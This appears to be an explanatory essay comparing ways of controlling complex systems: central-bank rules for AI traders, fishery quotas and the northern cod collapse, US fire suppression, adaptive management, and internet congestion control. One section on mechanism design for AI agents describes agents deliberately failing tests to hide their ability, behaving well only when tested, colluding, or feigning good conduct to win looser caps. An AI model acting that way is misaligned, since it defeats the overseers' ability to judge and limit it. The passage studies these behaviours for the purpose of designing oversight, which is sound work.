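Suppose the employer knows one method, which produces $100 and costs the worker $25 in effort. If the worker gets half the output, this method leaves them $25 after effort, and they will choose another only if it leaves them at least as much. Any such method must therefore pay the worker at least $25, so the employer, who gets the other half, also receives at least $25. A contract that paid $50 whenever output reached $60 would be much less safe for the employer. The worker might know, and would prefer, an effortless method that produces $60 just over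 half the time and nothing otherwise, which would leave the employer about $5 on average.

This supports simplicity, but it applies only indirectly to central banking. A central bank does not pay traders a share of anything, and Carroll's worker has one known goal, to earn as much as possible after the cost of effort. Carroll's simple contract also has no cut-off for the worker to aim at, whereas many blunt rules are little more than a cut-off.

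Blunt rules are also predictable. The pound's floor was about as simple and strict as a policy rule can be, and its simplicity made the bet against it easy to calculate. The £M3 target was simple too. A blunt rule is safe from this sort of attack only if the authority can keep it under pressure. Randomisation needs the same resolve. A central bank that drew lots over whether to rescue a failing lender would have to let the lender fail if the draw went that way, and Brunnermeier himself thinks promises not to rescue are not credible.

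A central bank has only a weak case for hiding its intentions about ordinary interest-rate decisions, where traders' foresight helps it. Brunnermeier does not say what a blunt interest-rate rule would be or how it would differ from the Taylor rule.

The authorities will have AI as well. Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asked whether the contest is between humans and AI or between two sides that each have both. Brunnermeier assumes traders would still have an edge, and suggests regulators should have a more capable model than any available to the public. Rajan also pointed out that lenders and regulators already deal with people whose reasons nobody can explain. Lenders ask for collateral, and regulators limit how much a firm can borrow. These protections work without anyone knowing why people act as they do, and they seem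 a more practical starting point than deliberate opacity.

Rajan doubted that AI traders would all act alike, and showed that three chatbots rewrote the same nursery rhyme in different ways, which is weak evidence about trading. Brunnermeier cites better evidence, an experiment in which simple learning algorithms coordinated more than language models did. Rajan concluded that changes to central-bank policy need more experience and debate.

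Brunnermeier calls his policy proposals speculative and says he deliberately chose an extreme scenario. He expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the dangers. Saphir reported for Reuters that central bankers at the conference found the paper useful for framing the question but were more concerned with immediate problems. The paper contains no model that could show how large the asymmetry must be before a blunt rule does better than a detailed one.

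### Incentives for agents with hidden goals and abilities

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for participants with private aims and information, treats the problem more exactly. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose goals and abilities are both unknown. The designer observes a report, such as a test score or behaviour during a trial period, and then sets rewards or permissions before the agent acts.

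They start from the premise that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. For example, a capable agent can deliberately fail a hard test, but an incapable one cannot pass it. They prove that whatever a designer can achieve with any set of rules, the designer can also achieve with rules under which every agent does best to report honestly and then follow its instructions, so the designer can consider only rules of that kind. The rules must also deter an agent from combining two deceptions, such as pretending to be weak and then using its full strength.

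In one application, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the amount to spend on an order. The agent can see this number, but the designer can't. The agent prefers to spend more than the right amount, and the excess is its bias. All numbers are equally likely, and losses grow with the square of the error. If the bias is known and is at most 0.5, the best spending cap is one minus the bias, which is 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.6 for a bias of 0.4.

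If the more capable agent has the smaller bias, the designer can give the looser cap to whichever agent passes a test. The less capable agent cannot pass, and the more capable one has no reason to fail, so the designer does as well as if it knew everything. If the more capable agent has the larger bias, giving the looser cap to the less biased agent would mean giving it to whichever agent scored badly, and the more capable agent would fail on purpose.

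Bergemann and colleagues show that the designer can then do no better than set one cap for everyone. If the two agents are equally likely and both can spend at least 0.9, that cap is one minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.71. The expected loss is about 12% higher than with full knowledge. This is a firmer argument for a coarse lever than Brunnermeier's, but it applies only when more able agents are also more biased, or when tests cannot tell the agents apart. Nobody knows how ability and bias will be related in future models.

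The two papers disagree about whether this approach can work. Brunnermeier holds that an AI agent has no fixed type to discover and that its explanations of itself are unreliable. Bergemann and colleagues do not need those explanations because an agent's behaviour in tests can serve as its report. Their theory allows for agents that behave well only during tests, but it requires an agent's goals to be stable enough to describe. They acknowledge that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so an owner who rewrites the prompt after the test may in effect have replaced the agent.

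The theory extends to several agents. A designer could reward each agent according to how well its report predicts the others' reports, which can make honesty worthwhile even when the designer cannot check the facts. If the agents' beliefs about one another differ enough and rewards can be unlimited, the designer can use this method to produce any outcome the agents are able to carry out. But the proof shows only that honesty is one stable outcome, and the agents might settle on another, such as collusion. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and leave the problem of preventing collusion to later work.

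Their framework is also static. The designer commits to the rules once, then the agents report and act. The operator of a real marketplace would revise a cap after seeing how agents behaved under it, and the agents could anticipate the revision. An agent might behave well for a month to earn a looser cap, so its good conduct would be weak evidence of how it would behave with more freedom.

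## How fisheries and forests failed under steady control

Fish cannot anticipate a quota the way traders anticipate an interest rate, but fisheries have still collapsed, sometimes after decades of steady catches, because the size of the catch was a poor indicator of the condition of the stock. Similarly, fire suppression in the western United States worked as forest agencies intended for years, while the forests slowly lost their ability to survive a shock.

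### Stability and resilience

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished stability from resilience, which ecologists had often treated as one property. A system is stable if it fluctuates little and returns quickly to its usual state after a disturbance. Its resilience is how large a disturbance it can take before it crosses a threshold into a different state and stays there even after the pressure is removed. Holling pictured a marble in a bowl with a slice cut out of its rim. The slope near the bottom determines how fast the marble rolls back after a push, and the height of the cut determines how hard a push it takes to send the marble out of the bowl.

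A system can be stable without being resilient, or the reverse. The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada, had broken out six times since the early 1700s, killing most of the mature balsam fir each time. Between outbreaks the fir crowded out spruce and birch. The outbreaks therefore kept all three kinds of tree in the forest, which was unstable but very resilient.

Trout catches in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and fell almost to nothing by the 1950s. The sea lamprey, a parasite that had arrived through a canal, probably triggered the collapse while its numbers were still very small. Holling argued that fishing had already left the trout population unable to absorb a shock, and that some other surprise would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come.

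### How a steady quota can empty the sea

Suppose a fishing ground can support 1,000 fish, and a stock of *N* fish grows each year by

*r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/1,000)

Here *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and the term in brackets shrinks as the stock grows. If *r* is 0.4, the stock grows fastest at 500 fish, adding 100 a year. A manager who wants the largest catch that can continue forever would keep the stock at 500 and set a quota of 100.

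If the true rate is 0.35, the stock can add at most 87.5 fish a year, and a quota of 100 destroys it. Starting from 500 fish, the stock falls by only 22%, to 392, in the first eight years, a decline that a rough survey could easily miss. The fleet lands its full quota every year for 19 years, but in the 20th year too few fish are left to fill it.

Taking 20% of the stock each year is much safer. With a growth rate of 0.35, the stock settles near 429 fish and the catch near 86. If a bad winter cuts the stock to 300, the fleet takes only 60 fish while the stock adds 73.5, so the stock recovers. A percentage builds feedback into the lever because the catch falls when the stock does, but it works only if somebody can count the fish.

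A fixed quota can be dangerous even when the manager has the growth rate right. The table uses a growth rate of 0.4. Each quota has a resting level, to which the stock returns after a small disturbance, and a lower threshold. If the stock falls below that threshold, it keeps shrinking for as long as the quota stays in force.

| Yearly quota | Resting level | Level below which the stock shrinks | Sudden loss it can take | Time to recover half of a small loss |
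|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 800 | 200 | 600 | 2.5 years |
| 84 | 700 | 300 | 400 | 4 years |
| 96 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 8 years |
| 99 | 550 | 450 | 100 | 17 years |

Raising the quota from 96 to 99 adds 3% to the catch and halves the loss the stock can survive. In this formula, the stock would still recover if fishing stopped in time, so the lower level is not a true threshold. Real populations can have one, for example if too few fish survive to find mates.

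### The collapse of the northern cod

Catches of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador peaked at about 810,000 tonnes in 1968, mostly taken by foreign trawlers, and then fell steeply. In 1977 Canada took control of the sea out to 200 nautical miles. Its policy, which seemed sensible, was to aim to take about 16% of the fishable stock each year. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), the quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984, and total catches stayed between 219,000 and 269,000 tonnes from 1982 to 1990.

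Within that steady total, the catch of the small inshore boats fell from 113,000 to 72,000 tonnes between 1982 and 1986, while the offshore catch, mostly by large trawlers, rose from 117,000 to 179,000. Inshore fishers began to question the official view of the stock.

In January 1989, government scientists concluded that the cod stock was only about two-thirds of their 1987 estimate. If so, a fleet taking 16% of the estimated stock was really taking 24%. They advised cutting the quota to 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000 to "minimize job losses". They advised 125,000 tonnes again for 1990, according to Oceans North (2019), a conservation group, and the government allowed almost 200,000. Over the two years, fleets caught 222,000 tonnes more than the scientists had advised. Between 1988 and 1992, the spawning stock fell from about 400,000 tonnes to roughly 100,000. The government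 closed the fishery on 2 July 1992, which put about 30,000 people out of work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

How the scientists overestimated the stock is partly disputed. They relied on research surveys and commercial catch rates, the amount of fish trawlers caught for a given effort. Trawlers look for dense shoals, and cod kept forming them as their numbers fell. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* found that the share of tows bringing up more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992. Surveys could mislead too. *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (Rose, deYoung and colleagues, 2000) reported that cod moved south in the early 1990s, so every index rose there while the stock as a whole declined.

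Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, called commercial catch rates a major source of overestimates of the cod stock. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* tested this by recalculating the stock from research surveys alone. It found that catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but it found no evidence that scientists' assumption about how catch rates follow stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Better surveys might therefore have given an earlier warning without preventing the collapse, especially since the government did not heed the warning it got in 1989.

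Researchers also disagree about what killed the cod. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the decline to fishing and finds that the few remaining spawners could still produce plenty of young. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) adds two other causes, extreme cold and the collapse of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. It estimates that natural causes alone would have killed about nine in ten older cod a year around 1992–94. Natural deaths are hard to separate from fishing deaths because fish missing from the catch records may have died naturally, or crews may have caught them and thrown them back dead. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, noted that the case for natural deaths had rested on the assumption that survey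 errors were independent across age groups.

The stock reached its lowest point in 1995 and stayed low for years with little fishing. Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024. At the start of 2026 there were about 542,000 tonnes of spawners (plausibly 423,000 to 696,000), 2.3 times the limit below which the government considers a stock critical. The commercial quota rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Oceans North (2026) objected to the latest increase.

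Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that it has lowered the limit, so the stock's status has improved more than the amount of fish alone would justify. Its scientists also left out data from tagged fish since 2020, which conflicted with the surveys for reasons they have not established. They project a 44% chance that the stock will shrink by 2029 if people catch about 64,000 tonnes a year, compared with 21% if nobody fishes. Cod have done worse in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence, where spawners were at 30% of their limit in 2025, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026).

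### A century of putting fires out

In August 1910, fires burned about three million acres in Idaho and Montana and killed more than 80 people. The US Forest Service, then five years old, resolved to put out every fire. From 1935 its rule was to control each one by 10 a.m. on the day after someone reported it. The rule was blunt, but anyone could understand whether crews had met it, and by that measure it worked. Crews still put out about 97% of wildfires before they grow large.

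Dry ponderosa pine forests had burned about every 5 to 25 years. These fires burned along the ground, killing saplings and clearing fallen needles, while thick bark protected the old trees. Without fire, the saplings grew into a dense layer that carries flames into the treetops. North and colleagues compared a 1911 timber survey of the southern Sierra Nevada in California with measurements from 2011 and found six to seven times as many trees in 2011, on average half the size.

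Suppression also changes which fires spread. Suppose ten fires start in a summer, nine in mild weather and one on a hot, windy day. Crews put out the nine and lose control of the tenth, so nearly all the land that burns does so in hot, windy weather. Kreider and colleagues (2024) call this the suppression bias. In their simulations, it affected fires over a human lifetime more than either fuel build-up or climate change did alone.

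Wildfires in the United States burned an average of 3.3 million acres a year in the 1990s and have burned about seven million a year since 2000, although the number of fires has fallen. Area can mislead on its own, since researchers estimate that California alone burned more than four million acres a year before 1800. Severity has increased more than area. Parks and Abatzoglou (2020) found that the area of western forest in which fire killed most of the trees rose about eightfold between 1985 and 2017.

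Suppression is only part of the cause. Abatzoglou and Williams (2016) estimated that human-caused warming nearly doubled the area of western forest that burned between 1984 and 2015. Logging the large, fire-resistant trees also did damage. In high, cold forests such as those of Yellowstone, severe fires were always rare and always killed most of the trees, so a few decades of suppression made less difference.

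Some of these changes are hard to undo. Holling described western rangeland where grazing and fire prevention had let shrubs and trees replace grass. In a 17-year experiment, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back once the trees were dense enough to take most of the water, so people had to remove the trees. In dry forests, thinning the trees and then deliberately burning the area reduces the severity of later wildfires by roughly 60 to 70%, but agencies treat only a small part of the land that needs it. Deliberate fires produce smoke and occasionally escape, and officials are blamed for that immediately, while the fuel they leave in place may burn when someone else is in charge.

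### The case against suppressing variation

In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) describe a common pattern in such failures. An agency chooses one product, such as timber or fish, and holds its supply steady. At first this succeeds. Industries invest on the assumption that the supply will last, and the agency concentrates on running its controls efficiently instead of watching the wider system. Meanwhile, the system loses the variety that helped it absorb shocks. When a shock arrives, those who depend on the supply demand more control, which makes the underlying problem worse. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

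Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, tested the effects of steady control in models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range. In the fishery model, a manager adjusted each year's catch to offset recent ups and downs. Catches became more even from year to year, but slower swings grew larger, and the stock collapsed sooner than it would have at the same level of fishing without these adjustments. A large, slow swing is more dangerous than many small ones because it can carry the stock to the point of collapse. Part of the effect arose because smoothing also slightly raised the average catch.

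Engineers call this the waterbed effect. In many linear systems, feedback that reduces variation at some frequencies must increase it at others, as pressing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. No equally general law covers ecosystems, so the fishery result depends on the model used.

Holling and Meffe do not specify which variation is critical or how much control is too much. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, points out that every kind of government needs some control and some simplification. A narrow target can protect the rest of a system, as when a law that protects one endangered species also preserves the forest it lives in. Cox also notes that private companies simplify in the same way as governments, and that communities managing their own resources also treat symptoms when the real cure is painful, so central government is not always to blame.

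The northern cod fit the theory only in part. The industry did come to depend on steady catches, and politicians put off cutting them. But the immediate failure was that Canada overestimated the stock and then allowed far more fishing than its scientists advised. Holling and Meffe also wrote that solutions could not come from more regulation, whereas the cod scientists had asked for stricter regulation.

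### Policy as an experiment

Adaptive management, which Holling and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed in the 1970s, treats a policy as a test of rival explanations. Suppose a manager of eight similar lakes does not know whether their fish grow at 0.35 or 0.4. The manager could set high quotas in four lakes and low quotas in the other four, then count the fish for several years. This would show which rate is right much sooner than setting the same quota everywhere, but it would put the four heavily fished stocks at risk.

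Adaptive management has proved hard to put into practice. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reviewed about 100 attempts and judged most of them failures because nobody ran the experiment. He gave three main reasons: agencies lacked the money for monitoring, decision makers did not want to admit uncertainty, and few people were willing to do the hard work of planning and leading a new programme. *Adaptive management of biological systems* reviewed 1,336 articles and found 54 projects that claimed to use the approach, of which only 13 had published monitoring data.

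Involving the public doesn't remove these obstacles. Walters, in *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, observed that Californians were keenly interested in where to put marine reserves but much less interested in monitoring whether they worked. *Appraising Adaptive Management* recommends the method only after the parties to a dispute have agreed on which questions to test.

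The Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River upstream of the Grand Canyon, is one of the better examples. Since 1963 the dam has trapped most of the sand that once built the canyon's beaches. In 1996 its operators released a week-long flood of about 45,000 cubic feet of water per second to rebuild the beaches. They grew, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing sandbars, and a good deal of it soon washed away. Scientists had expected the riverbed to hold more sand than it did.

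The operators therefore timed floods in 2004 and 2008 to follow storms that had brought in fresh sand from tributaries. These worked better, although the 2008 flood also helped non-native trout, which compete with a threatened native fish and eat its young. In 2012 the government adopted a protocol that allows a flood when enough new sand has arrived. The first experiment had disproved an assumption and led to a change in policy, but the change took 16 years, even though one operator controls the river's flow.

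### Testing a rule before using it

Simulation is a cheaper way to learn. Fisheries scientists write down many rival models of a stock, including pessimistic ones. They treat one model as the real stock, generate the flawed survey data a manager would get from it, use a harvest rule to set the catch from those data, and subtract that catch from the simulated stock. They repeat this over decades of simulated time for every model, then choose a rule that does acceptably in all of them. Economists used similar reasoning when they compared interest-rate rules across nine models.

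The stock of 1,000 fish can illustrate this on a small scale. The table gives the long-run yearly catch under several rules for three possible growth rates.

| Harvest rule | Growth rate 0.3 | Growth rate 0.35 | Growth rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Quota of 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 20% of the stock | 67 | 86 | 100 |
| 20%, with the stock overestimated by half | 0 | 43 | 75 |
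| 15% of the stock | 75 | 86 | 94 |
| 15%, with the stock overestimated by half | 56 | 80 | 98 |

Canadian scientists found in 1989 that the stock had been overestimated by about half. An error that large makes the 20% rule fail if growth is slow, while the 15% rule never does badly and yields only six fewer fish a year in the best case. Walters and Maguire drew the same lesson from the cod, that managers should aim for lower harvest rates when they are unsure how large the stock is. They also suggested closing large areas to fishing, which limits the share of the stock that boats can reach without anyone having to count it.

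In 2011, the commission that manages southern bluefin tuna adopted a rule that had been tested in simulations. The stock was then at about 5% of its unfished level. The rule sets the quota from survey results and catch rates, and limits how far the quota can change at one time. By 2023 the stock had reached about 23%, and the quota had more than doubled. Several good years for young fish and a crackdown on unreported catches also contributed to the recovery. Canada has also adopted a tested rule for the cod south of Newfoundland, but Fisheries and Oceans Canada still classes that stock as critical, as it has been since 2000.

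A simulated test covers only the possibilities someone thought to include. To run one for a population of AI agents, scientists would first need competing models of how agents respond to a fee or a cap. Fisheries scientists had decades of catch and survey data to build theirs.

### Whether intensive management works

Hilborn and colleagues (2020) gathered data on scientifically assessed fish stocks, which provide about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached their target levels. Regions with weaker management fished about three times as hard and had about half as many fish relative to their targets. The United States, which has required annual catch limits since a 2006 law, had rebuilt 50 depleted stocks by 2024.

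These results suggest that top-down control can succeed. Catch limits are coarse levers, and they have worked where governments measured the stock regularly and cut the catch when the stock fell. But countries that assess their stocks also tend to be richer and better at enforcing laws, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the limits.

The assessments may also overstate the health of fish stocks. Edgar and colleagues (2024) compared estimates for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. Scientists had tended to overestimate the size of overfished stocks, and some of the recoveries they reported did not appear in the later estimates. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that 35.5% of the world's stocks were overfished.

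### How much warning a threshold gives

A system near a threshold often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the quota table, the stock makes up half of a small loss in 2.5 years at a quota of 64, but needs 17 years at 99. Because the stock has recovered less from one disturbance when the next arrives, it also fluctuates more, with a variance more than five times as great at 99 as at 64. In principle, a manager could watch for slower recovery or growing variance without knowing where the threshold is.

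Careful monitoring of a small lake in Michigan has given early warning of ecological change. Carpenter and colleagues gradually changed the lake's food web by adding predatory fish, and saw warning signs more than a year before the shift was complete. In a later experiment, researchers added fertiliser to the same lake until the indicators signalled an approaching algal bloom, then stopped, and the algae declined.

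Ordinary data give much poorer results. O'Brien and colleagues (2023) applied the methods to plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most indicators did no better than chance. Many abrupt changes do not involve a slow approach to a threshold, and a sudden shock gives no warning. A fishery surveyed once a year may collapse before anyone can detect a trend in the variance. Carpenter and colleagues found in their models that control can also hide the warning signs, because a manager who smooths out every fluctuation removes the evidence of slow recovery.

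The operator of a marketplace for AI agents would have far more data, perhaps a reading every second. It could also create small disturbances, such as raising a fee slightly for a minute, and measure how long traffic took to return to normal. Nobody has shown that populations of AI agents take longer to recover from disturbances before they fail.

### What could erode unnoticed among AI agents

Researchers have identified two things that an operator could lose while every indicator looked healthy. One is human skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of the decline. The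 clinics would have had no reason to notice the decline while the AI was running.

The other is variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when several firms choose applicants with the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. Each firm has a good reason to switch to the algorithm, but when they all do, they lose the chance that one firm will spot a good applicant whom the others missed. A population of agents that run on a few shared models could lose variety in the same way.

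A count of completed tasks would not show either loss. Clinics could detect the first by regularly having doctors work without the AI. Their work would be somewhat less accurate on those days, a temporary harm like the few days of smoke from a deliberate fire.

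## Rules built into every participant

Each computer that sends data over the internet follows a rule for speeding up and slowing down, and together these adjustments keep the network from being overwhelmed. Nobody has to manage them the way a fishery manager estimates the stock, chooses a quota and makes the fleet obey it. The rule has worked for almost 40 years on machines that no one has a list of, which makes it an encouraging precedent for steering AI agents. But other internet rules that depend on the participants have done much worse.

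### The collapse of 1986

Computers send data over the internet in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive. If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, hold packets in a queue called a buffer when they arrive faster than the next link can carry them. When the buffer is full, the router discards new arrivals.

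In October 1986, the speed of the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the senders' software. The standard suggested a timer for detecting lost packets, but it could cope with a network only up to about 30% of its capacity. Above that, senders mistook slow acknowledgements for lost packets and resent packets that were still waiting in a queue. The extra copies made the queues longer, which led to more copies.

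Two years earlier, the engineer John Nagle had described this condition, in which more traffic leads to less useful work, and named it congestion collapse. His *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (1984) warned that the condition was stable. A saturated network would keep delivering a small fraction of its normal traffic, with every packet crossing it several times.

### Add one, halve on loss

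Jacobson and Karels limited each sender with a window, the number of packets it may have in transit without an acknowledgement. A new connection starts with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip, the time it takes for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. As the connection approaches the speed the network can handle, the window grows by only one packet per round trip. When a packet goes missing, the sender halves the window. A sender with a window of 16 packets would drop to eight and need eight round trips to get back to 16. If the sender has to resend the same packet repeatedly, it waits longer each time, typically twice as long, which is called exponential backoff.

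The increase is slower than the decrease because a network fills up easily and takes a long time to clear. Jacobson and Karels rejected an increase by a constant percentage because it would overshoot and make traffic swing wildly. Missing packets were a convenient signal because damage destroyed far fewer than 1% of packets on most routes, so a missing packet almost always meant congestion. Routers also already discarded packets when they were overloaded, so nobody had to change them.

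In a test of the rule, four simultaneous transfers shared one slow link. Without the rule, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were repeats, one transfer ran at a sixteenth of the fastest one's speed, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With it, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link. The cautious start also helped a connection that had a link to itself. On a link that could carry 20 kilobytes per second, the old software delivered 7 and the new version delivered 16. A computer's owner could therefore gain from the update even if nobody else installed it.

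### How two strangers come to share a link equally

*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) showed that the rule also tends to divide capacity fairly. Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 10 units, and one sends 8 while the other sends 2. Each adds one unit per round until the total exceeds 10, and then both halve their rates, which also halves the gap between them.

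| | First sender | Second sender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Before the first cut | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| After the first cut | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Before the second cut | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| After the second cut | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Before the third cut | 6.75 | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| After the third cut | 3.375 | 2.625 | 0.75 |

Adding the same amount to both senders' rates leaves the gap between them unchanged, while halving both rates cuts the gap in half. If the senders instead subtracted a fixed amount at each cut, the gap would stay at 6. If they raised and lowered their rates by the same percentages, the first sender's rate would always be four times the second's.

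Neither sender knows the link's capacity or how much the other is sending. Each round, they learn only whether the link is overloaded. Chiu and Jain proved that, among linear rules, senders with so little information must cut their rates by a percentage to be sure of approaching both full use and equal shares. They also found that raising rates by a fixed amount equalizes the shares fastest.

Their proof assumes that every sender gets the same signal at the same time and reacts before the next signal arrives. They warned that performance worsens as the signal takes longer to arrive, and that convergence isn't guaranteed if delays differ greatly.

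### A shared problem that nobody has to solve

Real networks have many links, and a sender's packets may cross several of them. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, proved that rules of this general kind still lead to a sensible result. In their model, each link sends out more congestion signals as it fills up. A sender with rate *x* adjusts it according to

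change in *x* = *k*(*w* − *xq*)

Here *q* is the combined strength of the signals from every link on the sender's route, *w* is a weight that sets how hard the sender pushes for capacity, and *k* determines how fast the sender reacts. The rate stops changing when *x* = *w*/*q*. The sender then behaves as if it had a budget of *w* and spent it all on capacity at a price of *q* per unit. No money has to change hands, because the price takes the form of lost or delayed packets.

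Each adjustment raises the same total, which is the sum of *w* × log(*x*) over all senders minus the congestion penalty on all links. A small increase in one sender's rate changes this total by *w*/*x* − *q* per unit. This change is positive exactly when *w* − *xq* is positive, which is when the rule makes the sender speed up. The network therefore moves towards the one set of rates that maximizes the total.

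Suppose two links can each carry 9 units. One connection uses both links, and each link also has a connection of its own. If all three connections have a weight of 1, the long one settles at 3 units and the short ones at 6 each, without any computer needing a map of the network. The price on each link is one-sixth, so the long connection's total price is one-third.

Kelly showed in a later review, *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, that the add-one-and-halve rule also acts as if it were maximising a shared total, though a different one. A connection's rate is roughly inversely proportional to its round-trip time, so a connection with a 20-millisecond round trip gets about five times the rate of one with a 100-millisecond round trip. The rule as engineers coded it therefore favours nearby computers, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

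The basic result assumes that signals arrive immediately and that senders ignore their own effect on the price. Kelly considered the second assumption reasonable when there are many users. It would be less reasonable for a company whose agents generated half the traffic.

Kelly also pointed out that network engineers know the rules each computer follows, because they wrote them, but have to work out what the whole network will do. With AI agents, it is also unclear how each agent makes its decisions. A result like Kelly's could apply to the ordinary software that transmits an agent's requests, but not to the model that decides what to request.

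### Senders that do not slow down

A program can leave the rule out. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, reported a simulation in which three connections that followed the rule shared a link with a sender that never slowed down. Most of that sender's packets crossed the shared link but were then discarded at a slower one just before their destination. As the sender increased its rate, useful traffic on the shared link fell from 99% of capacity to 11%. The sender never got more than 8.4% of the link's capacity through to its destination.

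More often, a program gains by breaking the rule. Floyd warned of an arms race in which companies sell ever more aggressive software as "faster". A program can also follow the rule on each connection but open several at once. If nine programs use one connection each and a tenth program uses nine, the tenth program gets about half the link's capacity. A web standard of the time recommended that browsers open no more than two connections to a server, but browsers later settled on about six.

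*Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1998) argued that engineers could no longer rely on every developer to include the congestion control rule, so the network itself had to help. For example, a router can give each connection its own queue, so that a sender that floods the router delays mainly its own packets. This makes sharing fairer, but Floyd noted that it does not reliably prevent collapse, since packets may still take up capacity on one link and then be dropped at the next.

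### Buffers that hide the signal

As memory became cheap, manufacturers built routers with larger buffers. Senders slow down when packets are discarded, and a large buffer discards fewer of them. Senders therefore keep speeding up until the buffer is full, and every packet then waits in a long queue, a problem engineers call bufferbloat. Judging by the buffer sizes cited in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues), home routers often have buffers that take one to three seconds to empty. A delay that long makes a video call almost unusable.

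Engineers responded by making routers signal congestion earlier. In 2012, Kathleen Nichols and Van Jacobson published a method called CoDel, which begins discarding packets once every packet over a tenth of a second has waited more than five milliseconds. Routers can mark packets instead of discarding them, if the computers at both ends understand the mark. Neither method helps on a router whose owner never updates it.

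The same thing could happen to a service for AI agents. If an operator accepted every request and let the queue grow, it would report very few refusals, and the agents would have no reason to send fewer requests. Waiting time would be a better indicator of overload than the number of refusals.

### New rules that take more than their share

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, cannot stop companies from using a different rule. In the IETF's March 2025 guidance, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge that two newer rules, CUBIC and BBR, spread widely before the IETF had reviewed them. CUBIC became the default in Linux, and Google introduced BBR in 2016. BBR estimates how fast the route can carry data instead of waiting for losses, and its first version hardly reacted to losses.

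Ware and colleagues found that one BBR connection took about 40% of a link it shared with 16 older-style connections, when an equal share would have been about 6%. They traced this to a cap on how much unacknowledged data a BBR connection could have in transit. Google had included the cap as a safety measure, but under competition it determined BBR's share, and it was calculated without regard to the number of competitors. At the time, YouTube used BBR by default and carried 11% of American internet traffic, so Google's choice affected many other internet users.

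Google has revised its BBR rule twice. In *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that the second version got less than its fair share of bandwidth against a single older-style connection. They cite studies in which the third version still tended to dominate CUBIC where buffers were small, and an estimate that all versions of BBR together carry about 40% of internet traffic. The IETF now asks designers to test a new rule against existing ones and to make it slow down drastically in severe congestion. This is only advice, and the internet has so far avoided another general collapse partly because the few companies that write most of the software want the network to keep working.

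### Rules that rest on goodwill

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors, known as crawlers, which pages to leave alone. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, when most crawlers belonged to search engines and researchers. A crawler that ignores the file can still get those pages unless the owner blocks it another way, so the rule relies on crawler operators caring about their reputation or the owners' wishes.

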